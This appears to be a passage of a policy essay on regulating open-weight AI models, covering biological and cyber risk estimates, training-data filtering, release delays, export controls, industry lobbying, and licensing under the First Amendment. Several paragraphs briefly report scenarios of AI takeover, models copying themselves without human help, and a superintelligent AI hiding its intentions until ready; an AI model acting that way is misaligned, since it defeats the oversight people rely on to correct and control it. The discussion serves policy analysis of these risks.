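The proposal also sets no numerical thresholds, and nothing yet makes developers apply the same ones. While Anthropic was adding safeguards to Opus 4, Özcan and colleagues note, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of an updated model, R1, that scored higher on a general benchmark. They call the two models functionally similar, which goes too far, since a general score is poor evidence about bioweapons. Still, the example shows that one developer's safeguards don't prevent another from publishing a capable model's weights. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership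 on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. An American legal threshold would bind American companies, but Americans could still download a Chinese model that exceeded it.

Free-speech law may restrict American thresholds too. It is unclear whether weights count as speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing regime should include free-speech protections either way. A law that requires testing would probably be easier to defend in court than one that lets officials forbid publication.

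### Who has to prove what

Özcan and colleagues want developers to show that a release is safe. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that regulators should instead have to justify restrictions. Governments would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only on confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures could not reduce. The commentary warns that businesses and public agencies will otherwise have to rent essential technology from a few companies and will be unable to inspect or adapt it. By the time it was published, developers had shared about 140,000 variants of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen.

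The two positions are closer than they sound, because the commentary's position would allow compulsory testing by outside evaluators and a documented release decision. They differ mainly on what should happen when the tests are inconclusive.

AI Frontiers also claimed that the best models gave attackers only negligible advantages. That was a reasonable view of biology in August 2025, and the laboratory trial with 153 novices later supported it. The claim is out of date for cybersecurity, where models have since found tens of thousands of vulnerabilities.

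Waiting for confident evidence is a poor rule when the feared event is rare and enormous. Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, tries to put numbers on it. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that open-weight models able to help amateurs make bioweapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. Most of those deaths come from a small added chance, somewhat more than 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like Covid-19, which killed around 30 million people. (A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths works out at 30,000 a year, so the full figure needs a higher chance or a worse pandemic.)

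If the true chance were 0.3% a year, the chance of a decade without such a pandemic would still be 97%. Both sides should therefore expect a clean record, so it can't settle the argument. But Greenblatt's estimate is very uncertain, because it depends on how many moderately competent people want to start a pandemic, which nobody knows.

Greenblatt still concludes that publishing such models would probably do more good than harm. Outside researchers could study them to learn how to make later, more powerful AI safer, and the public would better understand what was coming. Greenblatt estimates about a 30% chance that AI eventually takes control from humans, and puts expected deaths from AI takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. A year of open release would offset 100,000 deaths if it reduced that total by about one part in 16,000.

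Nobody can measure an effect that small, or even be sure it is a reduction. Greenblatt acknowledged that open weights could also speed up the development of dangerous AI. One commenter objected that safety researchers mostly use small open models and had barely touched the largest ones, so developers could publish the small models and withhold the largest. Greenblatt expected use of larger models to grow but agreed that the benefit was very uncertain.

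Greenblatt therefore wouldn't campaign for or against releasing models at this level. The harms of release would probably outweigh the benefits once models could make AI research about 1.5 times faster or could survive and copy themselves without human help. Greenblatt also concedes that open weights would be much less valuable if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to hosted models. Such access, perhaps through sandboxes, would weaken the main argument for publishing dangerous weights.

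### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Instead of withholding a whole model, a developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of it by removing the relevant texts before training. This leaves much less to uncover than refusal training, which only hides the knowledge.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, is the main test of filtering hazardous material out of training data. The team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, using an automatic filter to remove texts related to biological threats. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing required. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions used as a proxy for biothreat knowledge, and the team found no loss of unrelated abilities.

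The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on biothreat text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times what models protected by earlier methods could withstand. But the models could use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt. An attacker can therefore get around some of the protection by connecting a filtered model to a search engine or a folder of scientific papers.

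Anthropic found a smaller effect in an experiment published the same month. Its filter reduced a model's score on a test of weapons knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant harm to other abilities. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter cut the model's margin above chance by about a third.

Another approach is to train the model on everything but steer the dangerous knowledge into a part that the developer can remove. In December 2025 Igor Shilov and colleagues tested this on a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, with biology standing in for dangerous knowledge. During training, articles labelled as biology could change only a reserved set of parameters, which the researchers then set to zero. Restoring the biology took seven times as many training steps as it did after a standard method of making a finished model "unlearn" a subject. Labelling mistakes also weaken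 this approach less than they weaken filtering, because what the model learns from unlabelled biology articles tends to end up in the reserved parameters too.

Modular designs also work in larger models. FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI introduced in 2025, has up to 37 billion parameters and combines modules trained separately on different owners' data. When the researchers removed the module trained on news, the model got worse at news tasks and stayed about as good at other tasks. However, they built FlexOlmo to let owners withdraw their data, not to resist attackers.

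If a developer can remove a model's dangerous module, one training run could produce both an open model and a more capable hosted one. The public could download the version without the module, and vetted biologists could use the full version on the developer's servers.

Whether filtering training data would work for the strongest models is uncertain. Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 400 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models, and a model that large might infer some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology. OpenAI did filter some weapons-related material from the training data for gpt-oss, so the method is practical on a commercial scale. Greenblatt guesses that filtering or unlearning might cut the bioterrorism risk from an open model to a half or a third.

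Filtering is much less promising for cybersecurity than for biology. Dangerous virology is a small part of biology that most users never need, but finding flaws in software takes the same skill as writing and repairing it. A model that knew nothing about security flaws would write worse code. Moonshot did curb the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne, so some developers will accept this kind of loss without a law. How much this improves security depends on how easily a user can train the ability back in.

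### The months before open models catch up

Open models reach a given level of ability later than the best closed ones, even if their developers do nothing. In December 2026, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* measured this delay on a general index by looking up when a closed model had first matched each open model's score. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured the delay for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI, gives a separate estimate for hacking.

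| Source | Ability measured | Open-weight model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | 93 days |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, combined index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

AISI had found that open models trailed closed ones in hacking by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. But its result compares open models with closed ones from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that open models might not repeat those jumps as quickly. A later British and American test of Kimi K3 supports this caution. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that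 the model set a record for open weights but was far behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser. Its safeguards didn't stop it from helping.

Defenders can use a closed model to find and fix flaws before attackers get an open model that can find the same ones. Project Glasswing worked this way. Suppose system owners fix a fifth of the remaining flaws each month. Then 11% are left after ten months, 21% after seven, and 41% after four. A shorter delay between the closed and open models therefore leaves attackers with many more targets, and the owners who fix flaws most slowly, such as small hospitals, are the most exposed.

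A delay is not a tier, because a tier separates users by what they have shown about themselves and lasts until someone changes the rules. The delay ends for everyone at once, whenever another developer chooses to publish an equally capable model. A person whom Anthropic refused in May may be able to download such a model by December.

A head start also helps more in some fields than in others. In cybersecurity, a defender whose model is always six months ahead of the attacker's has a lasting advantage. Someone trying to make a pathogen needs only a model that is good enough, and once such a model is public, it remains available however much newer models improve. A few months is also very little time for legislation. The White House took 18 months just to replace its DNA screening policy.

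### Clouds, chips and export rules

People who run the largest open models usually rent the hardware. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies that provide access to models are often in the best position to deal with misuse. A cloud company could identify its customers, add its own filters and close an abuser's account, much as the developer of a hosted model can.

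Unlike that developer, it has competitors offering the same model. American law can require American clouds to check their customers, but it can't easily require the same of clouds abroad. A rule that made clouds check only their biggest customers would also miss attackers who spend little. AISI's simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. One long run cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro model at the company's advertised prices, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

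Export controls can apply to the chips, to the weights or to access over the internet. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risk from open models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

American export law generally exempts published information, so a control on model weights has to apply before the weights are published. The January 2025 rule on weights, since abandoned, covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Perkins Coie, and left out open-weight ones.

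A June 2026 order barred foreigners from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government claimed that giving access to a model counts as an export, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes as a novel claim. The order could not restrict foreign open models such as GLM-5.2, which came out the same month.

Chip controls act earlier, by limiting the ability to train and run models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) finds evidence that they limit Chinese companies' computing power, but they didn't stop DeepSeek from releasing highly competitive models. Once a model is public, chips elsewhere can run it. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, notes that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. This gives the U.S. government some influence over who offers those models and on what terms,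 if it is willing to restrict American companies' customers.

Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued in August 2026 that restricting American open models would push governments, universities and startups towards Chinese models without slowing China down. Another Just Security article adds that export controls on open models do little about misuse at home. A ban on Chinese models would have a similar weakness, because attackers would ignore it while companies complied. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory testing but also rejects a ban. His *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

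### Biology keeps a physical step, cyberattack barely has one

A model can explain how to make a weapon, but the user still has to get the materials and do the work. Controls on precursors, radioactive sources, laboratory equipment and DNA orders therefore apply whether the instructions came from a hosted model, an open one or a library book. They are the only controls here that can stop someone who already has an unrestricted model and a computer to run it on.

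Greenblatt thinks much better DNA screening, with serious checks on customers, could remove most of the biological risk from models that help amateurs. If filtering halved the risk and screening halved what was left, Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 expected deaths a year would fall to 25,000. This assumes that the two measures fail independently, which is optimistic because a skilled attacker is more likely than a beginner to get past both. Greenblatt doesn't expect screening to be enough once models can help experts design new weapons, because a new design may not match anything on a supplier's list.

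Physical controls also have to be in place to work, and some are not. Ammonium nitrate is still sold in the United States without federal buyer checks, and the new American screening policy won't be fully in force until October 2027. An open model makes these gaps more dangerous, but closing them doesn't require any agreement about AI.

A cyberattack needs little more than a computer, a connection and a target with an unfixed flaw. No supplier screens an order and nothing arrives by post. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each control can do against different attacks, assuming the attacker can download capable weights or soon will:

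| Control | Biological attack | Chemical or explosive attack | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Useful, but tests rely on harmless substitutes | Useful, with the same limitation | Useful, and simulated networks allow realistic tests |
| Filtering or removable parts | Promising in small models | Less promising, because much of the knowledge is ordinary chemistry | Weak, because attack and repair take the same skills |
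| Delay before open models catch up | Too short for most new laws or vaccines | Of little use | Valuable if owners fix flaws quickly |
| Checks by cloud companies | Weak, because asking for advice takes little computing | Weak, for the same reason | Some use against large or repeated attacks |
| Controls on materials, equipment and DNA | Strongest, if nearly all suppliers screen | Strong where sales rules exist | Almost none |

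Because so little can be controlled on the attacker's side, defence against cyberattack falls mostly to the owners of the targets. They can fix flaws, divide their networks so that one break-in doesn't open everything, keep backups offline and make sure staff can run essential equipment by hand. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so its results probably overstate how far the same models would get against a well-defended company, but many organizations that people depend on are not well defended. Banks and police can sometimes catch a criminal gang when it collects a ransom, but an attacker who only wants to shut down a hospital has no need to collect one.

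## Who sets the tiers, and who loses access

Release tests, vetted accounts and checks by cloud companies all need somebody to decide who passes. Anthropic and OpenAI set the tiers for models they sell, unlike the police and magistrates who certified dynamite owners in 1883, who didn't sell dynamite. A rule that made open-weight models harder to publish would also remove some of the two companies' cheapest competitors. Critics therefore suspect that tiers protect the companies that set them as well as the public.

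### The industry letter

The dispute escalated in July 2026, after Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of their cost. The Trump administration considered action against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organizations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions.

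The signatories argue that open weights let a school or a small firm build on an advanced model without training one or paying top prices for every task. Competition pushes prices down, and customers keep control of their data and don't depend on one supplier. Since attackers use advanced AI, defenders need similarly strong models.

The point about dependence is strong. A month earlier, one government order had led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* says this helped Chinese developers of open-weight models.

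The signatories also admit that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Yet they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for a product that its maker can recall, but thousands of people may have copies of a model's weights before anyone demonstrates harm.

Many of the signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips and cloud companies rent out computers to anyone who runs a model, whoever made it, and startups want cheap models to build on. Google and OpenAI, which mainly sell hosted models, joined days after the first signatories, once news coverage had focused on their absence (Masnick, 2026). The list eventually passed 230 names, but Anthropic was not among them.

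### Amodei's answer

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about attackers, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He conceded that such a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

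Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. (Alignment risks arise when a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.) He accepts much of what the letter says about access, competition and control, but doubts that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He fears that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

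The letter's case for defenders draws on cybersecurity, while Amodei's main counterexample comes from biology. Both could be right, which is a reason to set separate rules for each field.

Amodei doesn't explain what should happen to an open model that fails a compulsory test. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, calls his statement ambiguous on this point. Amodei praises open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", but the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If only a hosted model with filters could pass, compulsory testing would amount to a ban on open models.

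Anthropic has commercial interests here too. It sells access to hosted models and, when Masnick wrote, had never released an open-weight one. Amodei also wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, and such a crackdown would protect Anthropic's product. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused the company of using safety to defend its business. Commercial motives don't make either side's arguments wrong, but they are a good reason for someone other than a competitor to set the pass mark.

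*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) supports testing from outside the industry and a ban on models that fail. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, rejects the objection that only outlaws would then have these models. He replies that people have long said the same about guns, and that gun bans abroad have still improved public safety. Most users get weights through a site such as Hugging Face or run them on a big company's cloud, and American law can reach both. A ban would probably deter casual users. It would do much less to stop a determined attacker, who needs only one copy from anywhere, and MacCarthy accepts that controlling offshore supply would require cooperation with China.

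Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing system Drupal, thinks governments should rarely block the release of an AI model. In *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es), he argues that they should have to show both that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. The second is harder to show while developers in another country are only months behind. He also warns that rules only the largest companies can satisfy may protect them from competition without making anyone safer.

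The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving AI companies the protection from antitrust law that they want so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Companies that benefit from closed models would therefore have to release some models that compete with their own products, but someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

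### Power and the right to bear models

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) warned about gatekeepers before these products existed. Its argument starts from the claim that nobody can make a general-purpose tool impossible to misuse. A regulator who insists on safety would therefore have to keep the public away from the full model and offer a restricted service instead. People inside the companies, and perhaps in government, would still have the full version, and they would become extremely powerful if AI does. Others would try to buy, bribe or steal their way in, and a board that licenses developers would attract people who want to control it.

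Howard anticipated the present arrangement fairly well, since Anthropic sells the public a restricted version of a model that it uses in full. Vetted outsiders can get the less restricted version, which narrows the gap, but Anthropic chooses them. Open release would narrow the gap less than Howard hoped, because a company with 100,000 chips can do far more with the same weights than a person with one chip. Also, three years after Howard wrote, only a few companies can train a frontier model.

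Howard would regulate uses of AI instead of its development, punish people who do harm with it, and secure sensitive equipment such as DNA printers. Securing equipment fits the evidence on pathogens well. Punishment is a weaker safeguard against mass harm, because some attackers expect to die, as the Palm Springs bomber did.

Open Source Defense's *AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment*, a gun-rights newsletter from the summer of 2026, goes further and argues that dangerous technology should be spread widely, and that the good it does will counter the bad. It defends this freedom through the right to bear arms rather than the more usual right to free speech, because the right to bear arms already assumes that the technology is dangerous. Its main precedent is the internet, a disruptive technology that grew with little regulation and produced enormous benefits.

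Comparing open models to guns is more candid than claiming that the models are harmless. But each gun does limited damage, and an armed bystander may stop a gunman, whereas a second copy of a model doesn't stop an outbreak that the first one helped to start.

Gun law is also less permissive than the analogy suggests. If the American rules on bans and licences applied to AI, ordinary models would stay open, but the government could require a licence for the most dangerous ones, as long as the licensing was fair. The rules would also give developers a reason to release models quickly, because they could argue that a model with millions of users was already in common use and so should not be banned.

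### Waiting for the first disaster

Alexander expects open weights to prove unsustainable but would not campaign against them now. He argues that governments are much more willing to react to threats than to prepare for them, so early action is worth the political trouble only if the first warning would come too late. He thinks this is true of a takeover by superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready, but not of crime. Hackers using open models might do billions of dollars of damage, but governments would then act long before the internet collapsed.

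He applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and AI will make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He predicts that an anthrax mailing that killed two people instead of one would be enough to make the government ban everything.

Laws on explosives and pathogens usually followed attacks, sometimes within weeks. But the 1920 Wall Street bombing did not lead to permanent federal licensing, and the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing still has not led to federal checks on fertilizer buyers. Thousands of farms and dealers had a stake in ammonium nitrate, the fertilizer used in Oklahoma City, far more than the number of people who needed anthrax. Open-weight AI also has many supporters, with more than 230 organizations already defending it.

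The Palm Springs bomber consulted an AI chat program in 2025, and no general ban followed. This is a weak test of the prediction, since he killed only himself and the program may not have helped him. Investigators will often be unsure whether AI helped an attacker. If an attacker runs an open model at home, there may be no provider with records of the conversation.

Alexander himself raises the best objection, that AI might improve so fast that nobody attempts an attack between the mild stage and the catastrophic one. If that interval lasts a year and would-be bioterrorists make an average of five attempts a year at random times, the chance of at least one attempt in the interval is 99%. At an average of one attempt every two years, the chance is only 39%. Someone would also have to notice the attempt and trace it to AI early enough to pass a law before the year ends. Alexander replies that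 AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking would alert people to the danger in any case.

A law passed after a disaster would also control model weights less effectively than it would dynamite, because the model that caused the disaster would stay in circulation. That is tolerable if danger grows gradually, because the models already released would be the less dangerous ones. But if the first disaster is large, waiting means missing the only chance to control the model that caused it.

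The United States created its aviation regulator after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that waiting for a disaster before regulating may be too late for AI that escapes human control. They want lawmakers to plan a licensing system in advance.

Planning is less burdensome than banning, and it is compatible with Alexander's argument. The US government had done little planning when it intervened in June 2026. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, complained in remarks reported by PYMNTS that officials had hired none of the experts they needed and had produced an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" of approvals.

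### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and US courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people get permission before they publish. Whether the government could require permission to publish model weights depends partly on whether weights count as speech, which the Supreme Court has not decided.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher agree, relying on a 1990s case about Daniel Bernstein's encryption program, in which an appeals court protected readable source code but not the version meant for machines. The ruling never became binding precedent. It also fits AI awkwardly, because the machine running the weights produces language.

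On that last point, an essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a claim to be "pure speech". A restriction would then have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest, the hardest test in American free-speech law. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a limit on sending weights to others targets what the weights do, not what they express. Even if courts accept that argument, Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks the Court's recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

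The government can win a national security case in court and still fail to keep information secret. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. It later failed in much the same way with encryption software.

A licence is easier to defend than an outright ban on publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's system for approving films because it lacked procedural safeguards. Mark and Scher draw four requirements for licensing speech from that case and later ones: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Vagle sensibly advises including such protections whether or not weights count as speech. They give applicants a fair hearing,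 and they give the licence a better chance of surviving if courts later call weights speech.

### What makes a licence fair

The current federal system falls short at the first step, which is publishing a standard. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 expressly created no compulsory licence, according to Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*, and invited companies to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. The Next Web (2026) reported that later that month the administration pressed OpenAI to limit a new model to about 20 government-approved partners. Officials finished a fuller framework in August but kept it secret. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered. Applicants can't meet an unpublished standard or, if refused, show that officials misapplied it.

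A regulator can keep its test questions secret while publishing the criteria they check, such as that a model must not help a beginner make a nerve agent.

Deadlines need a rule for what happens when an office misses them. Automatic approval, which let the Charleston killer buy his pistol, would be worse for model weights than for guns because nobody could reverse the release. Automatic refusal would let an office block a model by doing nothing. *Freedman* set a better rule, which gave the censor a short, fixed period to either grant the licence or go to court to defend a refusal.

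Written reasons let an applicant correct a mistake and let a court check the decision. An appeal should go to someone who neither made the decision nor profits from it. Independent reviewers should also examine the system as a whole, as GAO did when it applied for radioactive materials under false names. They could test an AI company's verification the same way and count the honest applicants it turns away.

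A company's verification program can have some of these features, but it holds them on different terms:

| Feature | Licence under a statute | Company verification |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Set in public, and officials must follow them | Set by the company, which can change them |
| Deadline | Can bind the office | A target |
| Reasons | The law can require them | At the company's discretion |
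| Appeal | To a court or tribunal | To the company, or by applying to a competitor |
| Independent review | Auditors, courts and legislators | Whatever the company invites or the law requires |

Companies are usually faster than governments, and they can change their rules when attackers change their methods. Someone refused by one company may also be able to try another, which isn't possible when the state decides. But the First Amendment limits governments, not companies, so Anthropic doesn't owe a refused user any of the *Freedman* safeguards. A student or self-employed researcher without the right paperwork may have nowhere to take a complaint.

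When Americans buy guns, the dealer handles the sale, but Congress decides who is barred from buying. AI companies could likewise keep their fast checks and monitoring while a statute set the grounds for refusal and an outside body heard appeals. These safeguards are most needed in Anthropic's Specialized tier, where the company and the US government already review applications together. When officials help decide who gets a tool, the applicant should have the same rights as someone applying to the government directly.
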